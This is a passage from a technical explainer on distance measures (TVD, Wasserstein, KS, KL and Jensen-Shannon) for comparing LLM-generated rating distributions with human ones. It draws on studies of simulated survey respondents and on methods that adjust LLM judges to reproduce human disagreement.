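A more serious limitation is that the votes came from another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. Simulated personas often vary less than people do, so a judge that matches their votes may not match human preferences. Li and colleagues did test the judges on comparisons that three people had each labelled, but measured only how often the judges agreed with the majority. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed 73 percent of the time, which is weak evidence about whether it would predict a 60/40 split correctly.

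### A pooled match and item-level calibration

Li and colleagues point out that a judge that gives the true share of votes for the second response in every comparison is also calibrated. For example, among all comparisons for which it gives 70 percent, 70 percent of votes go to the second response. But a calibrated judge may not give the true share for each comparison, because comparisons with different shares can average out within such a group, as they can in the pool.

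Suppose that 90 percent of people say yes to each question in one half of a survey, and 10 percent say yes to each question in the other half. The table compares three models. Its third column is the binned calibration error, measured against the average share of people who say yes in each bin.

| Model's forecasts of "yes" | Pooled TVD | Binned error | Average item-level TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10%, as people answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
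| 50% for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10% and 90%, the reverse of people's answers | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All three models match the pooled human distribution, which is half yes and half no. The second model is also calibrated within bins, like a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day, but it cannot distinguish the two kinds of question. Only the item-level TVD separates all three models. An exact match on every item guarantees a match in every bin, which guarantees a pooled match, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

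The panel of 32 LLM judges from the previous section gives a real example, since its three sets of language-inference questions came from ChaosNLI. Li and colleagues split the panel's squared error into a part due to the difference between the pooled distributions, which is the average difference over all items, and a part that varies from item to item. The pooled part accounted for 11.3 percent of the error on MNLI, 4.8 percent on SNLI and 0.1 percent on αNLI. On αNLI, the panel's pooled shares were within about half a percentage point of the human ones, but the root-mean-square error on individual items was about 16 points.

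## Purchase-intent ratings: when the categories have an order

If everyone rates a product 4 out of 5, a model that always answers 5 is off by one point, and a model that always answers 1 is off by three. Both have a TVD of 1, because neither ever gives the human answer. TVD does not depend on the order of the categories, so it cannot measure how far apart two ratings are.

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, can. It is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving 10 percent of the ratings by two steps counts as much as moving 20 percent by one step. On a scale of $K$ evenly spaced points, it equals the sum of the absolute gaps between cumulative shares:

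$$W(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_q(k)-F_p(k)|$$

Here $F_p(k)$ is the share of human ratings at $k$ or below, and $F_q(k)$ is the same share for the model. In the example, the human cumulative shares for scores 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A model that always answers 5 has cumulative shares of 0 at all four scores, which differ from the human shares by 1 at score 4 only, so the distance is 1. A model that always answers 1 has cumulative shares of 1 at all four scores, which differ by 1 at scores 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is 3.

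The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest of these gaps:

$$\mathrm{KS}(p,q)=\max_k|F_q(k)-F_p(k)|$$

It is the model's largest error in the share of ratings above any cutoff. The next table gives all three measures for this example and for the earlier one in which people's ratings split 10/20/40/20/10.

| Human ratings | Model's ratings | TVD | KS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
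| All 4s | All 5s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 4s | All 1s | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10/20/40/20/10 | 0/10/80/10/0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10/20/40/20/10 | 15/0/70/0/15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The KS statistic uses the order of the categories, but it does not distinguish the first two models either. It is also low for the two models that give too many 3s, because it takes only the largest gap between cumulative shares, and their errors below and above the middle appear in different shares. This is a drawback because LLM ratings often cluster in the middle of the scale.

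*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* proves bounds that link Wasserstein distance to TVD. On a scale of $K$ evenly spaced points, they and the definition of the KS statistic give

$$\mathrm{KS}\le\mathrm{TVD}\le W\le(K-1)\,\mathrm{TVD}$$

TVD is the share of ratings that have to change for the two distributions to match, and each of these ratings moves between 1 and $K-1$ steps. On a five-point scale, a TVD of 0.10 therefore means a Wasserstein distance between 0.10 and 0.40. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by TVD gives the average number of steps these ratings move, which is 1.5 in the third row of the table and 1 in the fourth.

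### The distance between neighbouring answers

Unlike TVD, Wasserstein distance requires an assumption about how far apart the answers are. The formula in *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark of cultural awareness, multiplies each cumulative gap by the distance between the two neighbouring answers. Most studies set all these distances to 1.

When the answers on a scale are words, we can only guess that they are equally spaced. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) used a common purchase-intent scale on which 3 means "might or might not buy", 4 "probably would buy" and 5 "definitely would buy". The step from 3 to 4 might represent a bigger or smaller change in attitude than the step from 4 to 5.

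The choice of step lengths between ratings can change which model looks closer to the human ratings. Suppose one model's distribution matches the human one except that 30 percent of the ratings move from 4 to 5, and another's matches except that 20 percent move from 4 to 3. If every step has length 1, their Wasserstein distances from the human ratings are 0.30 and 0.20, so the second model is closer. If the step from 3 to 4 has length 2 instead, the distances are 0.30 and 0.40, and the first model is closer. TVD and the KS statistic are 0.30 and 0.20 in both cases.

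The distance between two ratings can be ambiguous even when the categories are numbered. ICLR's 2025 scale has no 7, so going from a 6 to an 8 is one step if you count categories and two if you count points.

### Simulated shoppers

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested models on 57 surveys about new personal care products. Each survey had shown one product idea to 150 to 400 people in the United States (9,300 in total) and asked them to rate how likely they were to buy it from 1 to 5. For each person, the researchers gave the same product slide to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now several generations old, and asked the model to play a shopper with the same age, gender, income and other known characteristics.

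Maier and colleagues obtained ratings in three ways:

- With direct rating, the model answers with a number from 1 to 5.
- With follow-up rating, it writes a short reply, and a new instance of the same model converts the reply into a number.
- With semantic similarity rating, a separate program compares the reply with five reference statements and spreads it over the five ratings.

The paper scores the distributions by KS similarity, which is one minus the KS statistic, averaged over the 57 surveys. It calls KS distance technically inappropriate because the distances between ratings have no measurable meaning. That objection applies more to Wasserstein distance, since the KS statistic uses the order of the ratings but not the distances between them.

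To measure how well the model captures the relative appeal of products, the paper correlates the model's average rating of each product with the human average. Human averages are noisy, so the paper also splits each survey's participants into random halves 2,000 times and correlates the averages of the two halves. The reported score, "correlation attainment", is the model's correlation with one half divided by the correlation between the halves.

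| Model and method | Correlation attainment (%) | KS similarity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 82 | 0.26 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o, follow-up | 85 | 0.72 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 90 | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Gemini, direct | 80 | 0.39 | 3.17 |
| Gemini, follow-up | 92 | 0.59 | 3.33 |
| Gemini, semantic similarity | 91 | 0.80 | 3.51 |

Most people answered 4 or 5, and the human average was 4.0. When asked directly for a number, the models usually answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. The occasional 2s and 4s were still enough for the models' average ratings to track which products people liked, because a correlation between averages does not depend on their level or spread.

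Maier and colleagues do not report TVD, but their KS figures also put bounds on it. The average TVD must be at least 0.74 for GPT-4o's direct ratings and at least 0.12 for its semantic similarity ratings. The TVD for the semantic similarity ratings could be as high as 0.48, because on a five-point scale TVD can be up to four times the KS statistic. A KS similarity of 0.88 therefore does not guarantee a close match in every category.

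Correlation attainment is also less strict than it looks. A model can score above 100 percent, even though Maier and colleagues describe the correlation between halves as the theoretical maximum, because the second half is a noisy sample. If the two halves had a correlation of 0.8, a model that predicted the true average for every product exactly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with either half, and so an attainment of 112 percent. A score of 90 percent means that the model predicted one group of shoppers' ratings nearly as well as another group of the same size did.

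### From text to a rating distribution

Semantic similarity rating uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

The method starts from the model's short reply, for example that the shopper would probably buy the product because it is easy to use. The program calculates the cosine similarity $\gamma_r$ between this reply and a reference statement for each rating $r$, ranging from "very unlikely to buy" to "very likely to buy". It then subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides by the total:

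$$p_r=\frac{\gamma_r-\gamma_{\min}}{\sum_s(\gamma_s-\gamma_{\min})}$$

The next table works through invented similarities.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reply | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Share without subtraction (%) | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| After subtracting 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Share (%) | 0 | 8 | 23 | 38 | 31 |

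The subtraction is necessary because statements about buying a product all resemble each other, even when they express opposite intentions. Without it, every reply would produce an almost flat distribution. The program repeats the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averages the results, then averages over all the simulated shoppers.

This procedure widens the distribution by design. If every simulated shopper wrote the same reply, direct rating would give a single number, but semantic similarity rating would still give the spread in the last row. A realistic distribution for a product is therefore weak evidence that the simulated shoppers disagree as real ones do. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys, so the match could be worse on new surveys.

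In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested a modified version of the method on 69 individual replies about eight topics. It gave the expected rating for 65 to 67 percent of them, or 77 percent with the embedding model that Maier and colleagues had used. When Claude and GPT-4o were asked to rate the same replies, they got 87 and 83 percent right. The better distributions in the purchase-intent study are therefore unlikely to come from rating each reply more accurately. Vera Pichardo points out that ratings that are too high and too low can cancel out in the overall distribution.

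In these tests, reference statements in everyday language gave 29 percentage points more exact matches than statements in formal survey language.

### A better distribution with a worse ranking of products

When Maier and colleagues left out the shoppers' characteristics, Gemini's KS similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and its average rating of 3.94 was close to the human average. But it rated nearly every product favorably, and its correlation attainment fell from 91 to about 16 percent. With the best single set of reference statements, correlation attainment fell from 92 to 50 percent.

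People rated the products so similarly that a model can match these distributions without distinguishing the products. The standard deviation of the products' average human ratings was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Predicting the pooled human distribution for every product, like the marginal baseline in the instant-noodle study, would therefore probably give a high KS similarity too. Maier and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is hard to tell how good 0.88 is.

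The same trade-off appeared in other tests. When the models rated products directly, telling them to use the upper end of the scale brought their distributions somewhat closer to the human ones but weakened the correlation. When GPT-4o saw only a text description of each product, direct rating had a higher correlation attainment than semantic similarity rating (90 versus 83 percent) but a far lower KS similarity (0.36 versus 0.84). Mapping text to the scale improved the distributions in every comparison, but it did not always improve the ranking of products.

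The results split the same way on a separate question about how relevant the product was. For Gemini, semantic similarity rating had higher KS similarity (0.81 versus 0.62), but follow-up rating had higher correlation attainment (91 versus 82 percent).

A company usually wants to know how different groups of customers respond, as well as the average customer. The simulated shoppers reproduced some differences by age and income, but did not consistently reproduce those by gender, region or ethnicity. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) cite this among several cases in which simulated panels matched the overall result but not the subgroup results. They recommend checking a panel against human answers for the specific population and question before relying on it.

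Pandey and Jajoo tested whether LLMs also recover people's reasons. They asked 94 women in India to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings, then coded whether price, trust in the evidence and other factors counted for or against buying in each explanation. Adding these reasons to a statistical model that already accounted for the shopper and the product cut its average error in predicting purchase intent from 0.86 to 0.63 points. On 30 difficult cases, however, using LLM-generated reasons produced a larger error (2.28 points) than leaving reasons out (1.76). The LLMs tended to repeat the product's selling points, for example by treating natural ingredients as an attraction for a woman who doubted that plants could protect her skin.

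### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Two other common measures come from information theory. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the human and the model's shares:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose people split 60/35/5 over three answers and a model splits 60/40/0. The TVD is 0.05, but the KL divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an answer that 5 percent of people chose. If the model gave that answer 0.1 percent, taken from the second answer, the KL divergence would be 0.15 with natural logarithms. With 0.001 percent, it would be 0.38. The TVD is about 0.05 in all three cases.

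KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. In the original example, it is 0.05 when the model's distribution comes first, because people also give every answer that the model gives.

This sensitivity is useful if the model must not rule out answers that people give, such as a rare but strong objection to a product. KL divergence also distinguishes a few large errors from many small ones. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* compares two distributions with a uniform one over ten categories. The first puts 60 percent on one category and 10 percent on each of four others, and the second puts 20 percent on each of five. Both have a TVD of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 1.08 and 0.69, respectively.

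A small KL divergence guarantees a small TVD, because the KL divergence, computed with natural logarithms, is always at least twice the square of the TVD. For instance, if the KL divergence is 0.02, the TVD is at most 0.10. A small TVD does not guarantee a small KL divergence, as the infinite divergence above shows.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

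$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, and with logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1. In the example it is 0.026. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.16 here. Readers need to know which one a paper uses, because the square root makes small differences look much larger.

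Neither KL nor Jensen–Shannon divergence accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone answers 4, the KL divergence is infinite both for a model that always answers 5 and for one that always answers 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 for both. For this reason, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) chose Wasserstein distance over these two measures for its ten-point scale.

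### Choosing a distance by type of scale

Recent studies often use different distances for ordered and unordered answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers with people's answers to 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and TVD for unordered ones. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does the same and notes that TVD is a special case of Wasserstein distance in which any two different categories are a distance of 1 apart.

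*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) and *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) also use Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. It is not always obvious whether answers have an order. For example, *Reading Between the Tokens* treats education as unordered, although levels of schooling usually have an order.

Studies that combine questions usually divide Wasserstein distance by its maximum, $K-1$ on an evenly spaced scale, so that it runs from 0 to 1 like TVD. The two measures are still not interchangeable, because the scaled distance is never larger than the TVD and is often much smaller. If every person gives the same answer and the model always gives the next one on the scale, the TVD is 1 regardless of the number of points, but the scaled distance is 0.25 on a five-point scale and 0.11 on a ten-point scale.

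An average over both types of question therefore depends on how many are ordered and how long their scales are. A topic with more unordered questions can look harder for a model just because TVD gives higher values. This doesn't affect comparisons on the same questions, such as Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4's average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when they asked it to predict how a person from the country would answer.

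Two 2026 studies of LLM judges also chose Wasserstein distance. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) preferred it to correlation, which misses differences in the shape of distributions, and to KL divergence, which is asymmetric and undefined when distributions do not overlap. They used a statistical model to estimate each text's underlying quality from the scores and applied the distance to those estimates, so their results do not measure differences in how often LLM judges and people used each score.

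In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with each other on feedback for dental hygiene students, without grades from human experts. They chose Wasserstein distance because most of the scores had five ordered levels from 0 to 1. On correctness, the Wasserstein distance between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol was only 0.165. But over the full set of responses, Claude gave the top score to 54 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 percent, so the TVD there was at least 0.25.

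### Why TVD is still useful on ordered scales

TVD is the share of ratings that would have to change for the two distributions to match, and it needs no assumption about the spacing between categories. It can also include answers such as "don't know", which have no place in the order. With Wasserstein distance, researchers have to leave such answers out or assign them a position.

Wasserstein distance can also be small when a model clearly doesn't use the scale the way people do. If people give 7s and 8s equally often on a ten-point scale and a model gives only 8s, half of the model's ratings are in the wrong category, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.5 points, or 0.06 when divided by the scale's nine-point range. This mismatch matters if a decision depends on whether a score is at least 8.

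Reporting both distances shows how many ratings are misplaced and how far. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, reports both. The conference-review scores in *PRAIB* show why this helps. Treating the scores as evenly spaced from 1 to 10, and calculating from the category differences given earlier, produces these figures:

| Model | TVD | Wasserstein distance (points) | Average move per misplaced rating (points) |
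|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.632 | 1.47 | 2.3 |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 1.43 | 3.3 |
| Gemma | 0.396 | 1.13 | 2.9 |

By Wasserstein distance, DeepSeek and Qwen are almost equally far from the human reviewers. DeepSeek misplaced many more ratings, but Qwen's misplaced ratings were further from where they should have been. TVD shows the first difference, but seeing the second also requires Wasserstein distance.

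A single combined score loses this information. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distance with equal weight. The result reflects both the order of the answers and the overall mismatch, but it can't be read as a share of ratings or a number of steps. A study with room for only one summary number on an ordered scale should also report the signed category differences, so that readers can calculate TVD, the KS statistic and Wasserstein distance.

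## LLM judges adjusted to reproduce human rating distributions

Researchers can also adjust an LLM judge until its rating distribution comes close to the human one. Some retrain the judge, some change its internal activations while it runs, and others correct its output afterwards. All these methods need a set of items that several people have rated.

### Training on the shares of votes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so that their token probabilities would match the shares of human votes. The work appeared at NeurIPS as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). For an item with human shares $p$ and model shares $q$, training minimizes

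$$L=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-(1-\alpha)\log q_r$$

where $r$ is the label that most people chose. The KL divergence is 0 only if the model gives the exact human shares. The other term, a cross-entropy, penalizes the model for giving the majority label a low probability, however many people disagreed. Chen and colleagues added it to stabilize training, and the best results came with $\alpha$ at about 0.8.

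The formula implies that the cross-entropy term favors slight overconfidence. The loss is smallest when the model gives each label $\alpha$ times its human share, plus an extra $1-\alpha$ for the majority label. If people split 60/40 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the loss is smallest at a prediction of 68/32, which has a TVD of 0.08 from the human shares.

Chen and colleagues also perturb the human shares during training. Many items have only about five votes, so a model that matched them exactly would learn sampling noise. At each step, the method looks for the shares near the observed ones with the largest KL divergence from the model's current prediction, and trains on those. It can move up to about 18 percentage points from one answer to another, slightly less than one vote in five. If people split 60/40 and the model predicts 90/10, the target becomes about 42/58. This pushes an overconfident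 model harder towards the minority answer.

The training data came from four datasets. SNLI and MNLI have about five labels per sentence pair. In SummEval, experts and crowdworkers rated news summaries from 1 to 5. In MT-Bench, at least one person compared each pair of chatbot answers and chose A, B or a tie. The next table gives the results for Qwen on held-out items. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's top label matches the most common human label.

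| Dataset | KL, untrained | KL, trained on majority label | KL, trained on shares | Accuracy, untrained (%) | Accuracy, majority label (%) | Accuracy, shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 83.5 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 22.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.6 |

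Training on the shares matched the distribution of human ratings more closely than training on the majority label, with almost no loss of accuracy. It didn't clearly raise accuracy either, since the 0.8-point lead on SummEval amounts to about eight of the roughly 1,000 test items.

The perturbation mattered most on MT-Bench. In a separate test there, the KL divergence was 0.675 with the perturbation. Without it, the divergence was 0.831, almost the same as with majority-label training (0.833). This makes sense because the KL and cross-entropy terms are identical when an item has only one vote, so only the perturbation can make the model less certain.

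Chen and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are naturally closer to human distributions, but their results are mixed. On SNLI, GPT-4o was far more accurate than untrained Llama (85.5 percent compared with 64.9) but further from the human distribution (a KL divergence of 1.75 compared with 0.90).

### Steering a frozen judge

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the judge's weights unchanged. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Human-Residual Steering (HRS) adds a correction to the hidden state $h$ at one layer, just before the judge gives its rating:

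$$h'=h+\alpha V a(x)$$

The columns of $V$ are directions, usually eight, shared by all items. The coefficients $a(x)$ set how far to move in each direction for item $x$, and $\alpha$ here sets the overall strength. A linear rule calculates the coefficients from the hidden state and the judge's original rating probabilities. The remaining layers then run as usual.

Training fits the directions and the rule to individual human ratings. It uses the ranked probability score for ordered scales and cross-entropy for unordered ones. The ranked probability score is a proper scoring rule that adds up the squared gaps between cumulative shares.

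Lyu and colleagues first checked whether a correction at one layer could be enough to reproduce human rating distributions. When they calculated the correction from each test item's own human ratings, the average distance between Qwen's distribution and the human one fell from 0.565 to 0.179. This is a weak test, because the correction was calculated from the same ratings it was meant to reproduce, and the scales have only three to six options.

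The tests cover 14 benchmarks from eight groups of datasets. Eleven have ordered ratings: four qualities of summaries in SummEval, four qualities of chatbot replies in Topical-Chat, and one benchmark each from FLASK, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The three unordered ones are ChaosNLI, DynaSent (sentiment) and Scruples (who is to blame in an anecdote). The main measure is Jensen–Shannon distance with natural logarithms, which has a maximum of about 0.83 instead of 1.

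| Judge | Benchmarks | Unadjusted | Best output correction | HRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 0.565 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 0.490 | 0.387 | 0.367 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14 | 0.555 | 0.367 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.551 | 0.356 | 0.336 |

The output corrections have an advantage here because the researchers picked the best one for each benchmark after seeing the test results. HRS still came closer to the human ratings in 46 of 52 comparisons.

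Jensen–Shannon distance has the same weakness as item-level TVD when there are few votes, and most of these benchmarks have about three raters per item. Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes and researchers ask three of them. A forecast of 90 percent has an expected distance of 0.20 from their votes, while a forecast of 100 percent has an expected distance of only 0.10. A judge could therefore improve its score by being too certain.

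Two other results suggest that this is not the only reason for HRS's lead. When Lyu and colleagues scored predictions against individual ratings with proper scoring rules, HRS beat every output correction on 12 of 14 benchmarks. On ChaosNLI, where each test item has 100 labels, HRS reduced Qwen's distance from 0.371 to 0.198, while the best output correction reduced it to 0.214. But the lead depends on the measure: in one of the three runs, HRS had worse KL divergence than one of the output corrections on 8 of 14 benchmarks.

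HRS needs no human ratings for the items it judges, and all the HRS results above are for items outside its training data. It works much less well on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. On seven five-point benchmarks, the average ranked probability score (lower is better) was 1.096 for the unadjusted judge, 0.473 for HRS trained on the same benchmark, and 0.850 for HRS trained on another one. Using HRS for a new criterion will therefore probably require human ratings on that criterion.

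### Correcting only the output

Users of a closed commercial model usually cannot change its weights or hidden states, but they can correct its answers. *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl et al., 2026) proposes a method for doing this, called NAPHA. It sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution, then trains a small neural network for each group to map the judge's distribution to the human one, with KL divergence as the loss.

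Lyu and colleagues reimplemented NAPHA and tested it with Qwen on their 14 benchmarks. It reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.449, or to 0.396 when they gave the networks the logarithms of the probabilities. A single network for all items reached 0.416 without logarithms, so sorting items by entropy did not help on average. The test may have put NAPHA at a disadvantage, because Steindl and colleagues designed it for verbalized distributions and Lyu and colleagues used token probabilities.

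The best output correction, Dirichlet calibration, is simpler. It takes the logarithms of the judge's probabilities, forms weighted sums of them and converts the results back into probabilities. It reached 0.377 and did better than HRS on two of three benchmarks with only 100 training items.

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) uses an even simpler method. It takes only the judge's top label and learns which label people usually give when the judge gives that one. In one task, it learned that when the judge called a question "non-serious", a nurse usually called it "not medical". Agreement with people rose by an average of 142 percent across 29 tasks, although a percentage increase can be this large just because agreement started low.

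In Lyu and colleagues' tests, this label-only method reduced the distance to 0.393, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement that HRS did. It predicts the same human distribution for all items that the judge labels the same. Most of the gain from HRS may therefore come from learning how people generally use each scale rather than from predicting which items they dispute. A baseline that predicts the pooled human distribution for every item would test this further, but Lyu and colleagues did not include one. Such a baseline would probably do well on summary consistency and fluency, where about 85 percent of the ratings are 5s.

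Other output corrections use more than the judge's rating. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) fits regressions to both the judge's score and its written rationale. *SAJA* prompts the judge for several rubric scores in one call and learns how to combine them. Lyu and colleagues found that this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rank correlation with human scores on 11 benchmarks from 0.449 to at most 0.474. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical model of how human and LLM judgments differ, and needs only a small set of human labels.

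### Distribution match, ranking and accuracy

The next table shows whether the three kinds of result improved together for Qwen2.5-7B. In the last three rows, the distribution match is the average Jensen–Shannon distance, and the rank correlation is between the judge's expected score and the average human rating.

| Method | Distribution match | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on shares, Chen and colleagues' results | Better on all four datasets | Not reported | Better than untrained, about equal to majority-label training |
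| The same method, reimplemented by Lyu and colleagues | 0.565 → 0.338 | 0.449 → 0.630 | Better than HRS on 8 of 11 benchmarks |
| HRS | 0.565 → 0.352 | 0.449 → 0.579 | Better than other methods for frozen judges on at least 8 benchmarks |
| NAPHA, reimplemented by Lyu and colleagues | 0.565 → 0.449 | Worse than HRS, change not given | Not given |

HRS and the reimplemented training method both improved the distribution match and the ranking, and the training method did better than HRS on both. Quantile mapping changes the distribution but cannot improve the ranking. HRS and the training method can improve both because they learn from human ratings of particular items and use more information about each item than the judge's score. Neither method guarantees both improvements. With Llama as the judge, HRS slightly improved the distribution match for the naturalness of chatbot replies, but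 the rank correlation fell from 0.439 to 0.369. That test had only 72 items, so the drop could be chance.

Neither paper reports TVD, but the divergences they report imply bounds on it. For HRS, the Jensen–Shannon figures imply an average TVD between 0.18 and 0.50, compared with 0.46 to 0.80 for the unadjusted judge. For Chen and colleagues' method on MNLI, the KL divergence of 0.23 implies an average TVD of at most 0.34. The accuracy results for HRS on ordered scales count wins against other methods, so they don't show how much accuracy changed from the unadjusted judge. The rank correlations for methods that leave the judge's weights unchanged are not directly comparable, because HRS used every training item while *SAJA* used at most 1,500.

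Training a judge doesn't always improve its agreement with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters in eight languages, mostly Indian ones. It treats a judge's scores as a vector and uses one angle to measure how closely they line up with human scores. Training made the judges' scores more spread out but did not improve their alignment by this measure. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as the human raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58 to 66 percent as much as the raters agreed with each other.

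### Using the mean of an inaccurate distribution

A judge's distribution can be useful even if it is far from the human one. A judge's score is usually the one with the highest token probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this score with the mean of all possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. The mean consistently predicted human preferences better, whether the judge assessed responses one at a time, in pairs or in lists.

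Suppose a judge gives one response a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and gives another a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 3. The responses tie if they are compared by most likely score, which is 4 for both, but their mean scores are 4.4 and 3.6. People might spread their ratings of both responses from 1 to 5, so the TVD between the judge's and human distributions could be large. The judge's means would still rank the responses correctly if people preferred the first.

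For the same reason, asking the judge to reason step by step can make its ratings worse. Wang and colleagues found that it narrowed the judge's distribution, so taking the mean captures less information.

Probabilities also carry information about human agreement. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), the full probabilities were closer to the human vote shares than the top label alone in all six combinations of dataset and model. The study also checks whether more people agreed with the top label when the model gave that label a higher probability, by grouping texts with the same top label according to that probability. Such a relationship can be useful even if the probabilities are too high.

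A judge can also supplement human ratings without matching them exactly. Lyu and colleagues estimated average human ratings on two benchmarks from HRS predictions for all items and human ratings for 10 percent of them. The estimates were as precise as if they had collected 38 to 39 percent more human ratings. Using the unadjusted judge instead improved precision only a little or reduced it.

### Should a judge copy human disagreement?

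These methods treat the spread of human ratings as something a judge should reproduce. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) defend this view by describing human label variation as legitimate disagreement that reflects different perspectives. They object that preference datasets routinely reduce several people's answers to one label. Li and colleagues, who trained judges on single votes with the Brier reward, argue that an ideal judge should distinguish a 50/50 split among people from an 80/20 split or full agreement.

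But some of the spread in human ratings comes from mistakes. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out that people get tired and misread guidelines, and they list avoiding these problems as one advantage of LLM judges. A judge trained to match every human rating could learn to imitate these mistakes.

The human ratings that a judge is trained to reproduce can be poor, as they are in SummEval. Lyu and colleagues found that the five crowdworker ratings were identical copies in 807 of 1,600 records, and that the crowdworkers' averages were practically unrelated to the experts' (correlations of 0.01 to 0.07). They therefore used only the expert ratings. Chen and colleagues describe their SummEval data as including both groups, so their judge may have learned partly from these copies. The copies also raise the correlation between raters,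 which weakens Narayanan's evidence from the same dataset that the crowdworkers' ratings were consistent with each other.

ChaosNLI is better evidence for legitimate disagreement. Given its checks on annotators and the close match between two groups of 100 people, random carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. However, both groups could have misread the instructions in the same way.

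Too few votes can also distort the target, even if every rater is careful. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) compares the original MNLI labels, about five per item, with the 100 per item in ChaosNLI. The average TVD between the two distributions was 0.295. Without training on human label distributions, Llama 3 had a TVD of 0.284 from the ChaosNLI labels, and 0.266 when its prompt included human explanations. A judge that matched the original labels perfectly would therefore be no closer to the ChaosNLI labels than Llama 3 was.

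Kohli estimates how many labels per item a training set needs. On ChaosNLI, about ten labels gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, but a model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree on. Most of the HRS benchmarks have three to five labels per item.

Whether an LLM judge should reproduce human disagreement also depends on its purpose. A company that wants to predict customer ratings needs the judge to reproduce the disagreement, whatever its cause, because real customers will also be tired or careless. But a judge used to check whether a summary contradicts its source would be less accurate if it copied the share of people who missed the contradiction.

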